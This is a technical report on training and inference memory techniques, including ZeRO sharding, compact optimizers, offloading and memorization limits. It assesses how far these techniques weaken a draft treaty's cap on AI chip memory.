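The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each chip holds a complete copy of the model and its optimizer state, and processes its own share of the training data. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same update. A cluster of 64 chips therefore stores 64 copies of the model and optimizer state.

ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues developed at Microsoft, removes the duplicates by sharding: each chip keeps only its own fraction, or shard, of the data. It has three stages, each of which includes the one before. With P parameters and N chips, each chip stores:

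| Stage | What the chips divide | Bytes per chip | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 chips | Total for the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 16P | 120 GB | 7,680 GB |
| 1 | master weights and averages | 4P + 12P ÷ N | 31.4 GB | 2,010 GB |
| 2 | gradients as well | 2P + 14P ÷ N | 16.6 GB | 1,065 GB |
| 3 | working weights as well | 16P ÷ N | 1.9 GB | 120 GB |

Sharding requires no extra arithmetic and, in its first two stages, no extra communication. Ordinary data parallelism already moves about 2P numbers to and from each chip at every step, first to add up the gradients and then to distribute the result. ZeRO uses the same two transfers, except that each chip receives only the gradients for its own shard and then sends out updated weights.

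In stage 3, no chip has all the weights, so the chips must fetch each layer's weights from one another just before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. This raises traffic to 3P, or 1.5 times as much, which can leave the processors idle on a slow network.

Sharding greatly weakens a limit on the memory of each chip. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that 1,024 chips could hold the training state of a trillion-parameter model with 15.6 GB on each, so a limit of 32 GB per chip would not have prevented such a training run. The lack of processing power was a bigger obstacle, since they estimated that training the model on the chips of the time would take more than a year.

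A cap on a cluster's total memory is much less vulnerable. The last column of the table falls from 7,680 GB to 120 GB, which is one full copy. To go lower, a developer has to make the copy smaller or move part of it to ordinary memory or disk.

The first section's estimate that 1,280 GB can train 80 billion parameters assumed a single copy spread across the cluster's sixteen H100s. With a full copy on each chip, the cluster could train only 5 billion. Before ZeRO, developers could already split a model by dividing each layer's arithmetic among chips or giving different layers to different chips, so ZeRO's real gain was smaller than 16-fold. But these older methods could be slow. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split each layer of a 40-billion-parameter model across two machines, each chip ran at less than 5% of its top speed.

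Activations can contain duplicates too. When eight chips share the work of each GPT-3 layer, part of the calculation normally runs in full on all eight. By Korthikanti and colleagues' formula, each chip then stores 23 × s × b × h bytes per layer. Together the chips store 184 × s × b × h bytes, although a single copy of the activations takes only 114 × s × b × h. Their method, sequence parallelism, removes the duplicates by giving each chip a different stretch of the text for that part of the calculation. Selective recomputation then lowers the multiplier from 114 to 34.

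Together, the two methods cut activation memory about fivefold and increased throughput by 29% to 32% compared with full recomputation, on models of 22 billion to a trillion parameters. For the two largest models, the extra time per layer fell from 36% to 2%. These results show that developers can shard activation memory, although *Reversible Foundations* says they cannot.

### Storing Adam's averages in fewer bytes

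Adam's two averages take up 8 of the 16 bytes per parameter. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced 8-bit Adam, which rounds both averages in blocks, each with its own scale, much as weights are quantized. This reduces the averages to about 2 bytes per parameter and the total to about 10.

The average of squared gradients is harder to round. Suppose a block contains the values 1 and 0.0001. With 255 evenly spaced steps between 0 and 1, the smaller value rounds to 0. Adam divides by the square root of this value, so the next change to that weight could be enormous. If the program takes square roots before rounding, 0.0001 becomes 0.01, which it stores as 3 ÷ 255. Squaring that gives about 0.00014, which is inaccurate but large enough to avoid an enormous change to the weight.

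*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used this square root for the second average and a similar adjustment for the first. Without the square root, training failed for a small language model.

*Beyond Dense Adam States* (2026) measured the saving on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits instead of 32 cut their memory from 8,393 MiB to about 2,120 MiB and raised perplexity by only 0.42. However, perplexity was still about 73, so the test covers only early training, when small errors have had little time to build up.

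*BReD* (2026) stores the optimizer's averages in as few as 4 bits. It reduces their storage by 79% to 86% and changes perplexity by at most 0.3, but training runs 5% to 16% slower. Its longest run used 100 billion tokens, on a model of only 120 million parameters.

### Keeping fewer averages

Other methods store fewer numbers. Adafactor, from 2018, keeps only a total for each row and each column of a weight matrix's squared gradients, and estimates the individual entries:

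> estimate = row total × column total ÷ grand total

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, Adafactor stores 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In tests reported in *Beyond Dense Adam States*, its state for a 1.1-billion-parameter model took 3.6 MiB. *NOVAK* (2026) describes the loss in quality compared with Adam as negligible.

*AdamPM* (2026) instead lets groups of 8 or 16 weights share one average of squared gradients, which cuts the memory needed for these averages by 87.5% or 93.75%. The method performed about as well as Adam, even when the researchers had tuned Adam carefully. They stress the tuning because comparison with a poorly tuned Adam can make a rival method look better than it is.

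GaLore, from 2024, saves memory because a gradient matrix often contains much less information than its size suggests. It projects the gradient onto a smaller matrix, keeps both of Adam's averages at that smaller size, and expands the resulting update to full size. With 512 rows instead of 4,096, the averages and the projection together take less than a fifth of the memory the averages normally take. APOLLO uses a random projection, which takes less computation to obtain.

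These methods can at most double the size of a trainable model, because they leave 8 of the 16 bytes per parameter in place. With no optimizer state except the master weights, 1,280 GB would hold 160 billion parameters instead of 80 billion.

### Muon and the methods large developers use

Muon, from 2024, keeps one average per weight instead of Adam's two, so it needs 12 bytes per parameter instead of 16. It adjusts the average gradient of each weight matrix as a whole so that the update is about equally strong in every direction, which takes a few extra matrix multiplications per step. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) had to shard the optimizer state to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with Adam, but not with Muon.

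Muon also saves compute, reaching a given loss with 48% to 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needs, according to *Muon* (2025). The average that Muon keeps is no smaller than Adam's, as *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) points out. Muon therefore increases the size of model that fits under a memory cap by a third, but roughly doubles the training a developer can do under a compute cap.

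Sharding complicates Muon, which needs a whole gradient matrix at once, because ZeRO normally cuts matrices into pieces. *Dion* (2025) cites an estimate that Muon would add only 0.5% to the arithmetic of training Meta's Llama 3 405B, but notes that existing software made many chips repeat the same work. *DMuon* (2026) reported training steps that took within 2% of AdamW's time on average.

Moonshot has used Muon to train models with up to a trillion parameters. *Dion3* (2026) attributes this partly to luck, because the training software of the time divided data in a way that suited Muon. Most of the matrices in Moonshot's mixture-of-experts design were also small. For V4, DeepSeek designed its own method, which assigns whole matrices to chips and wastes less than 10% of the memory involved.

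Muon has spread quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use the same variant of Muon as DeepSeek does. DeepSeek uses another method that keeps a single average for its largest lookup tables, where Adam would have taken too much memory.

DeepSeek-V3 took a more cautious approach in 2024. It kept both of Adam's averages but stored them in 16 bits, with no observable loss in performance. Master weights and gradients stayed in 32 bits, so the total was 12 bytes per parameter (4 for the two averages, 4 for the master weights and 4 for the gradients), plus any low-precision working copies. DeepSeek had room for this because it sharded the high-precision data across many chips. A developer limited to 1,280 GB would have more reason to shrink that data.

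### Getting below 8 bytes

To save more memory, a developer has to shrink the weights and gradients too. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme that uses 6 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the master weights, 1 for the gradients and 3 for the optimizer's two averages.

FlashOptim needs 7 bytes but keeps more precise master weights. It avoids storing each weight twice by splitting the master weight into the 16-bit working weight and an 8-bit correction. The rounding error can never exceed half the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so the program only has to record where in that narrow range it lies:

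> correction = (master weight − working weight) ÷ half the gap × 127, rounded

For a master weight of 1.002, the working weight is 1 and half the gap is 0.0039, which gives a correction of 65. From these two numbers, the program recovers the master weight to within a millionth. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues combine this with 16-bit gradients and 8-bit averages:

> 2 (working weight) + 1 (correction) + 2 (gradient) + 1 + 1 (averages) = 7 bytes

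When used to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the method cut peak memory from 175 GiB to 113 GiB without slowing updates. The model scored 74.98% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.09% for ordinary AdamW. A pretraining test also showed no measurable loss of quality, but the model had only 124 million parameters. It is still unknown whether 7 bytes per parameter are enough for months of pretraining at the frontier.

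Gradient release saves 2 more bytes. The program updates each layer as soon as it has computed that layer's gradients, then deletes them. This works only if all of a step's texts go through the model together. A developer short of memory usually feeds the texts through in small groups and adds up the gradients, which have to stay in memory until the last group is done. Gradient release can therefore require more memory for activations.

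*PowerStep* (2026) replaces Adam's two averages with a single 8-bit average, which takes just over 1 byte per parameter. Making the same replacement in FlashOptim would bring the total to about 6 bytes per parameter, or 4 with gradient release.

### How large a model 1,280 GB can train

The table divides the draft treaty's limit by the bytes per parameter to get model sizes, which leave no room for activations. The rows are alternatives, so their gains do not multiply.

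| Method | Bytes per parameter | Largest trainable model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, a full copy on each of 16 chips | 16 on every chip | 5 billion | none |
| Adam with full sharding | 16 | 80 billion | up to 1.5 times the network traffic |
| Adam with 16-bit averages, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 107 billion | almost none |
| Muon | 12 | 107 billion | steps about 2% longer, but about half the total FLOP |
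| 8-bit Adam | 10 | 128 billion | almost none |
| FlashOptim with AdamW | 7 | 183 billion | almost none |
| FlashOptim with gradient release | 5 | 256 billion | all texts must go through together |

At 7 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's training state takes 1,225 GB, which leaves 55 GB for activations. Storing all the activations for one text would take 275 GB, and selective recomputation would still need 82 GB. Full recomputation fits because it needs less than 8 GB, but it adds about a third more arithmetic to each step.

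Fitting the model into memory does not make the run practical. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model of GPT-3's size on a trillion tokens would take:

> 6 × 175 billion × 1 trillion = 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP

Sixteen H100s running at half their top 16-bit speed would need 4.2 years to complete the training run, or 5.6 years with full recomputation. The run would also use slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether.

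Recomputation may also count against a compute cap. Korthikanti and colleagues distinguish the operations a model's training requires from those the hardware actually performs. If inspectors count the operations performed, a developer who uses full recomputation has only about 7.5 × 10^23 of the 10^24 FLOP left for the training itself. A memory cap and a compute cap together are therefore somewhat stricter than either one alone.

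The number of parameters that can be trained under a fixed memory cap has grown slowly. Rajbhandari and colleagues gave 16 bytes per parameter as the standard in 2019, and Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues still did in 2026. If every developer had switched to 7 bytes in 2026, the number would have grown by a factor of 2.3 in seven years, a cap decay of about 1.13 per year. This counts only parameters, and a model can be far more capable than a 2019 model of the same size.

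Fine-tuning can take far less memory than ordinary training because it doesn't have to change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so only the added weights need gradients and optimizer state. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits. At 4.25 bits per parameter, 1,280 GB holds up to 2.4 trillion frozen parameters, less whatever space the activations and added weights take up. That is thirty times the limit for ordinary training and almost as large as the biggest model the cluster could run in that format. The method changes how a model learns, and Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues warn that it is not equivalent to training all the weights. Even so, a memory cap that prevents a developer from training a large model from scratch may do little to stop them from fine-tuning one that someone else has released.

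## Experiments that move data out of high-bandwidth memory

The methods covered so far mostly reduce how many bytes a developer has to store. Offloading keeps the bytes but moves them out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into ordinary server memory or flash storage, which are slower and cheaper. The chip fetches each piece as needed.

### From HBM to flash storage

Besides its AI chips, a server has an ordinary processor, the CPU, with its own memory, called host memory. It also has solid-state drives, which store data in flash. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, give typical figures for a server with an Nvidia H200:

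| Level | Capacity | Speed | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory inside the AI processor | about 0.1 GB | 80,000 GB/s | not given |
| HBM | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | about $20 |
| Host memory | 2,000 to 4,000 GB | about 200 GB/s | $5 to $12 |
| Flash | over 10,000 GB | 5 to 14 GB/s | about $0.10 |

Host memory is also easier to expand, because HBM has tighter power and heat limits, according to *Memory Offloading for Large Language Model Inference with Latency SLO Guarantees* (2025).

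The link between the AI chip and the host is often the slowest part of the path. An H200's link carries at most 64 GB/s in each direction, one seventy-fifth of its HBM bandwidth. Chips in the same server may also have to share bandwidth to the host. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) reports that one Nvidia V100 could read host memory at 12 GB/s, but sixteen reading at once got only 3 GB/s each. Nvidia's GH200 avoids much of this problem by packaging a CPU and an AI chip together, with a link about seven times as fast as the H200's.

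### When computation hides the wait

Offloading costs no time if the data arrives while the chip is busy with something else. The usual method is double buffering: the chip computes one layer from one buffer while the next layer's weights arrive in another. The condition is:

> bytes to fetch ÷ link speed ≤ time the chip spends computing meanwhile

When Yuan and colleagues turned off double buffering in their training system, its speed fell from 266 trillion operations a second to 183 trillion.

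Suppose an H200 runs the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections, with all 140 GB of weights in host memory. For a single user, each token takes:

> 140 GB ÷ 64 GB/s = 2.2 seconds

With the weights in HBM, the same user would get about 34 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.14 milliseconds, so doing it during the transfer would save almost no time.

A larger batch helps because one transfer of the weights serves every token in it. To stay busy for 2.2 seconds, the chip has to process about 15,500 tokens per pass. A long prompt or a training batch can supply that many. It is harder to reach that number when generating text, because each user contributes only one token per pass and needs a separate key-value (KV) cache. With eight key-value groups and 1,000 tokens of text per user, each cache takes 0.33 GB, so the H200 has room for about 420 caches.

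Those 420 users would together get about 190 tokens a second, although each would wait 2.2 seconds per token. Keeping the 16-bit weights in HBM would leave room for only three users, who would together get about 100 tokens a second, so offloading nearly doubles total output. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits would do far better than either, since both the weights and hundreds of caches would then fit in HBM, so an operator has little reason to offload weights until quantization is no longer enough.

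### Training with data in host memory and flash

*ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) kept the 16-bit working weights on the AI chip and moved the gradients, master weights and Adam's averages to host memory. It also used the CPU to update the weights. The CPU is much slower than an AI chip, but an update takes a fixed amount of arithmetic per parameter, however many tokens are in the batch. Only 4 bytes per parameter cross the link at each step, 2 for the gradient going out and 2 for the updated weight coming back.

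With this method, a single V100 could train a model of 13 billion parameters, roughly ten times the previous maximum. The chip ran at 40 trillion operations a second on a 10-billion-parameter model, compared with 30 trillion on a 1.4-billion-parameter model without offloading. The transfers evidently did little to slow training, though the higher speed may be due to the model's size rather than to offloading, because larger models tend to use a chip more efficiently.

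ZeRO-Infinity also moves the working weights, and can put everything in flash. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate the resulting speed, assuming that transfers and computation do not overlap at all:

> share of top speed = (operations per byte × link speed) ÷ (operations per byte × link speed + top speed)

For weights and gradients, the number of operations per byte transferred equals the number of tokens a chip processes in each step. With 1,024 tokens, a 70 GB/s link and a chip that can reach 70 trillion operations a second, transfers take about as long as computation. The chip would spend about half its time computing if the two ran in turn, but with perfect overlap the transfers could add no time. Optimizer state needs much more bandwidth, up to 1,500 GB/s across the cluster, because the program updates it at the end of a step, when no other computation is left to overlap with the transfers.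 Checkpointed activations need only 1 to 4 GB/s.

A single V100's 12 GB/s link was too slow to deliver the weights. ZeRO-Infinity therefore has each chip fetch a different slice of every layer over its own link. The chips then exchange slices over the faster connections between them. On a machine with sixteen V100s, this gave a combined 48 GB/s from host memory or 25 GB/s from flash.

With ZeRO-Infinity, a machine with 512 GB of HBM, 1,500 GB of host memory and 28,000 GB of flash could train a model with a trillion parameters, whereas the best method without offloading reached only about 20 billion. For models of up to 100 billion parameters, each chip ran at more than 40 trillion operations a second, compared with about 70 trillion when the researchers switched off transfers to the host. On 512 chips, training a 500-billion-parameter model was about as fast with ZeRO-Infinity as without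 offloading.

MegaTrain stores the model mainly in host memory and uses the AI chip only for computation. It brings in one layer at a time, sends the gradients back as soon as they are ready, and runs Adam on the CPU. With a single H200 and 1,500 GB of host memory, Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters. They count 12 bytes per parameter, so the largest model needs 1,440 GB, which nearly fills the host memory. *Horizon-LM* (2026) describes an almost identical design that reached the same size on the same hardware.

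On a GH200, MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 264 trillion operations a second, about a quarter of the chip's top 16-bit speed. This was 1.84 times as fast as an offloading version of ZeRO. The advantage was larger on an Nvidia A100 with an ordinary host link, where MegaTrain reached 122 trillion operations a second and the ZeRO version reached 10 trillion. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory could also train the model, at 341 tokens a second. Models trained with MegaTrain were about as accurate as those trained with the older systems.

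These speeds are fast enough for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. MegaTrain exceeded 250 trillion operations a second with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one GH200 could fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens in about 21 hours, but pretraining it on a trillion tokens would take 24 years.

### Generating text in very large batches

FlexGen, from 2023, applied the same idea to running a model on tasks that don't need immediate results, such as extracting information from a company's documents. It loads one layer's weights and applies them to many groups of prompts in turn before moving to the next layer. Between turns, it keeps each group's cache in host memory or flash.

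*FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) ran OPT-175B, whose weights take up 325 GB, on an Nvidia T4 with 16 GB of memory. The server also had 208 GB of host memory and 1,500 GB of flash. FlexGen generated 0.69 tokens a second, compared with 0.01 for earlier offloading systems. It reached this speed by processing 256 prompts together, and the whole batch took about 12,000 seconds to produce 32 tokens per prompt. Four-bit weights and caches raised the speed to 1.12 tokens a second, mainly because the program no longer had to read from flash.

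Even with these large batches, the chip was computing only 13% of the time while generating text, compared with 82% while reading prompts, as the rule about hiding transfers would predict.

When the cache is in host memory, FlexGen can have the CPU compare the new token with earlier ones. The AI chip then sends the CPU a single token's data instead of fetching the whole cache. This reduces the traffic about a thousandfold for a text of 1,000 tokens.

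### Fetching only the experts a token needs

A mixture-of-experts model suits offloading better, because each token uses only a few of the model's experts. An operator can keep the most-used experts on the AI chip and the rest in host memory. But the model selects the experts for each layer only when it reaches that layer, so the chip often has to wait for them to arrive from host memory.

The slowdown depends on how often the needed expert is already on the chip. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism* (2025) reports that with 20 of every 60 experts kept on the chip, the needed expert was there only 33% to 44% of the time. At 40%, producing an answer took 3.81 times as long as with the whole model on the chip. *MoE-CORE* (2026) compared methods on a Huawei Ascend chip limited to 84 GB of memory. One comparison method, software that fetches weights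 layer by layer in advance, was so slow that the researchers capped its answers at 128 tokens, while the other methods could write about 1,000.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading*, let the CPU run some of the missing experts itself. The CPU and the AI chips work at the same time, so a layer takes roughly:

> the longer of: CPU computing time, or chip computing time + bytes fetched ÷ link speed

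Their program, AdaOffload, measures these times on each machine and keeps adjusting how many experts to fetch. They tested it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose 4-bit weights take up about 156 GB, using Nvidia L4 chips with 24 GB of memory each. With eight requests running at once, one L4 generated 4 tokens a second when it had to fetch every missing expert and 28.5 when the CPU helped. Eight L4s generated 86.2 tokens a second without the CPU's help and 90.8 with it. The CPU makes less difference with more chips because fewer experts are missing from the chips' memory.

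Offloading experts can be worthwhile even when the whole model fits in memory. Keeping all the experts in the memory of the eight L4s left room for a cache of only 124,000 tokens. Moving some experts out made room for 1.1 million. For long texts, Zheng and colleagues found this faster than keeping every expert on the chips and moving old cache entries out instead.

Speculative decoding allows each expert transferred from host memory to process several of the predicted tokens. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Inference by Hiding Offloading Latency with Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports 2.5 times the output of an earlier offloading system.

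In the most extreme case, Li (2026, *DeepInfer-Mac*) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion parameters, on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. Li compressed the weights to about 362 GB, kept 8 GB in memory and left the rest on the drive. Each layer uses 6 of its 384 experts per token, so the laptop read about 2 GB of expert weights for every token. It generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second and took over five minutes to begin answering a 3,764-token prompt. Fetching the next layer's likely experts early raised generation speed by 21%. Li has not measured how much quality the compressed model lost.

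### Engram, a lookup table that can stay outside HBM

DeepSeek's Engram makes part of the model easier to offload. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe it as a huge table of learned vectors for short sequences of words:

1. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers.
2. The program fetches those rows.
3. The model multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1, depending on how well it fits the context, and adds it to its own calculation.

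When the input contains "Alexander the Great", for example, the model can retrieve stored information about the phrase instead of computing it over several layers.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so the program can request the rows before the model starts computing. Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion parameters in host memory, attached it to the second layer of models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and transferred the rows while the first layer was computing. On an Nvidia H800, throughput fell by 1.9% for the smaller model and 2.8% for the larger one. At 16 bits per parameter, the table would take up 200 GB, more than twice the chip's HBM.

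DeepSeek has since used Engram in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists 196 billion parameters in Engram and 552 billion in the rest of the model. According to LMSYS (2026), the Engram tables take up 189 GiB (about 203 GB), and the SGLang inference software can keep them in host memory. An operator can thus move about a quarter of the model's parameters out of HBM with little loss of speed.

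Developers probably could not move most of a model this way. With the total number of parameters fixed, Cheng and colleagues got the best results when Engram took 20% to 25% of the parameters a token leaves unused. A larger share left too few experts. The tables also do different work from the rest of the model. When the researchers switched them off, the model kept only 29% of its score on a trivia test, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. During training, DeepSeek's design spreads the tables over the AI chips' own memory, so Engram does less to weaken a cap on training.

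### Storing caches between requests

A KV cache sits idle while a user thinks of a reply or a programming agent runs a test. Instead of deleting it and recomputing it later, an operator can move it somewhere cheaper. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model and eight key-value groups, the cache is 33 GB. An H200 would need:

> to fetch it from host memory: 33 GB ÷ 64 GB/s = 0.5 seconds
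>
> to fetch it from flash: 33 GB ÷ 14 GB/s = 2.4 seconds
>
> to compute it again: at least 14 seconds

Newer attention designs make the cache smaller and so much faster to fetch. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 890 bytes of cache per token, so its cache for the same text is 89 MB, which could cross the link in under 2 milliseconds.

Patel and colleagues described this kind of offloading as common practice by August 2025. Operators keep active caches in HBM, less active ones in host memory and rarely used ones in flash. Flash wears out if a program rewrites it too often, so caches that change quickly belong in host memory.

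Huawei's Unified Cache Manager, introduced in 2025, sorts cache data among HBM, host memory and solid-state drives according to how soon the model is likely to use it. It also reuses stored caches when the same text comes up again.

Nvidia sells a similar system, in which its Dynamo software moves idle caches to flash storage called CMX. Several servers share the storage, so a conversation can resume on a different machine. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), a company blog post, reports that HBM per chip rose by about 3% between Nvidia's last two generations, while throughput per dollar on a test of AI agents rose by up to 30 times. The throughput figure is a vendor's best case, and the chips, CPUs, networking and software all changed together, so it cannot show how much offloading contributed.

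### What high-bandwidth flash can replace

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) would put stacks of flash beside the AI processor, as HBM does with DRAM. SanDisk announced the idea in early 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists three grades in the emerging specification, from 256 GB per stack at 384 GB/s to 512 GB at 3,072 GB/s. HBF should offer 8 to 16 times the capacity of HBM at roughly the same cost.

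The chip-design company OXMIQ modelled a rack of 72 AI chips running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in 4 bits. The two versions of the rack below would have equal cost and power:

| Memory | Capacity | Combined bandwidth | Copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM only | 20,700 GB | 1,584,000 GB/s | 9 |
| HBF only | 294,900 GB | 922,000 GB/s | 72 |

With HBF, each chip could hold a whole copy of the model instead of sharing one among eight. But the rack would take 0.32 seconds to read everything in its memory, compared with 0.013 seconds with HBM. HBF therefore suits large data that the chip rarely reads in full, such as the experts of a very large model. OXMIQ concludes that HBF cannot replace HBM for most workloads. Training is an especially poor fit because it rewrites the weights and optimizer state at every step. An active KV cache is also a poor fit because it changes constantly.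 These figures are modeled estimates rather than measurements of working hardware.

### Limits on HBM and limits on all memory

Offloading reduces the amount of HBM a developer needs, but the data still has to be stored somewhere. The table compares the amount of data in some of these experiments with the amount of memory the AI chips could read directly. The T4, the L4 and the laptop use cheaper types of memory than HBM.

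| Experiment | Data to store | Chip memory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajbhandari and colleagues, training 1 trillion parameters | 20,000 GB | 512 GB | 39 |
| Yuan and colleagues, training 120 billion parameters | 1,440 GB | 141 GB | 10 |
| Sheng and colleagues, running 175 billion parameters | 325 GB | 16 GB | 20 |
| Zheng and colleagues, running 284 billion parameters | 156 GB | 24 GB | 6.5 |
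| Li, running 748 billion parameters | 362 GB | 24 GB | 15 |

The draft treaty's limit of 1,280 GB equals the HBM of sixteen H100s in two servers. If the limit covers only HBM, the two servers could also have 4,000 GB of host memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that host memory could hold the training state of a 250-billion-parameter model, compared with 80 billion for the HBM alone. Flash could hold the training state of a much larger model. If the limit also covered host memory and flash, the maximum would stay at 80 billion parameters.

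The treaty's compute limits would still constrain pretraining. For a 250-billion-parameter model, 10^24 FLOP allows fewer than three training tokens per parameter. Fine-tuning a released model takes far less arithmetic, so a limit on HBM capacity restricts fine-tuning the least.

Most of this weakening also predates the draft treaty. ZeRO-Infinity could already train a trillion-parameter model with 512 GB of HBM in 2021, four years earlier. Newer systems have mainly made offloading faster, so the capacity gain should not count as new weakening of the cap each year.

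Offloading weakens limits on memory bandwidth less than limits on memory capacity, because an offloaded model usually has to wait for data to cross a link that is even slower than the limited memory. The delay matters little to a developer who can process a batch of documents overnight, but a company that wants to serve a large model to many people at conversational speed still needs fast memory for the weights and caches in active use.

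## Mathematical limits on how far memory can shrink

The methods in the earlier sections store the same information in less space or in cheaper memory. Researchers have measured, and in some cases proved, how little space that information can take. The firmest limits concern facts, because a model can't derive a fact like a stranger's date of birth and has to store it.

### How many facts a weight can hold

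Information theory measures facts in bits. Picking one city out of 200 equally likely ones takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. No file can hold more bits of facts than it has bits, which gives a floor for any model:

> smallest possible size in bytes = bits of facts ÷ 8

To test how close real models come to this limit, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 10 million people. Each had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, which together held about 47.6 bits of information. The researchers wrote these details into short English biographies and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them, repeating each fact about 1,000 times.

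They then measured how much each model still didn't know:

> missing bits = −log₂(probability the model gives to the right answer)

A model that assigns the right city a probability of 1 has stored all 7.6 bits. If it assigns a probability of one half, it has stored 1 bit less, or 6.6. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the stored bits for all names and details, ignored the rest of each sentence, and divided by the number of parameters. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3, whatever their depth or width. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

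In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of random tokens instead of language. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The researchers knew exactly how many bits each dataset contained, and measured memorization by subtracting the bits still needed to reconstruct the dataset with the model's help. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no additional data.

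The two figures differ at least partly because the experiments measure different things. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English, which Allen-Zhu and Li don't count.

In a newer experiment, described in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small models on random facts, showing them each fact up to 40,000 times. Counting every parameter, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, and the figure was levelling off. They also found that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width. This seems to exceed the limit, but it leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every word the model knows and made up 99% of the parameters in the largest test.

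Theory also allows far fewer parameters than these experiments suggest. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can memorize N facts with roughly √N parameters. Memory does not shrink in the same proportion, because each parameter must hold more bits. A million independent yes-or-no facts take a million bits, so a model with 1,000 parameters would need about 1,000 bits per parameter. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) therefore counts bits per parameter as well as parameters.

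### How much room the weights have left

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The table shows the memory needed to store 14 billion bits at the capacities they measured.

| Weight format | Bits of facts per parameter | Parameters needed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 7 billion | 14 GB |
| 8-bit | 2 | 7 billion | 7 GB |
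| 4-bit, rounded after training | 0.7 | 20 billion | 10 GB |
| Smallest possible | | | 1.75 GB |

Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits lost no facts, but rounding to 4 bits lost so many that a 4-bit model would need more memory than an 8-bit one to store the same number. The 4-bit result is probably too pessimistic for current models, because they tested only one early rounding program on models they had filled with facts, and developers now often plan for rounding when they train a model.

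A 16-bit weight can shrink at most 16-fold, to a single bit. Models with 4-bit weights have only a factor of about four left. (A program could average less than one bit per weight by deleting some weights or coding them in groups, but the floor for facts would still apply.)

A model that is full of facts can shrink less than that. If it stores 2 bits of facts per parameter, no format can shrink its weights below 2 bits each without losing some of the facts. Starting from MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per weight, such a model can shrink by a factor of at most about 2.1. For a model as full as those of Morris and colleagues, the limit is less than 1.2.

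Released models are probably not that full, because most rare facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in their training data. Poor training data also wastes capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold when seven eighths of the training text was junk, but only 2-fold when they marked the useful text with a special token. Developers may therefore be able to fit more knowledge into the same memory by improving the training data, without storing each weight in fewer bits.

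Mixture-of-experts models save much less memory than computation when storing facts. In the same experiments, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet it stored about three-quarters as many facts as an ordinary model of the same total size. The number of facts a model can hold thus depends mainly on its total parameters, which a limit on memory capacity restricts.

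### How accurately a cache can be rounded

For the key-value (KV) cache, there is a proven limit on rounding error. Zandieh and colleagues measure the error as the squared distance between a vector of length 1 and its restored version. They prove that for any method using b bits per number, there are vectors for which the average error is at least:

> smallest possible error = 1 ÷ 4ᵇ

Removing one bit therefore quadruples the minimum error. The proof uses vectors that point in random directions because they have no pattern that would help a program compress them.

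The table compares this minimum with the error of TurboQuant (the rotation-based method described earlier) without its correction step. The last column shows how many bits a perfect method would need to match TurboQuant's error, calculated from the formula.

| Bits per number | Smallest possible error | TurboQuant's error | Bits a perfect method would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
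| 2 | 0.063 | 0.117 | 1.55 |
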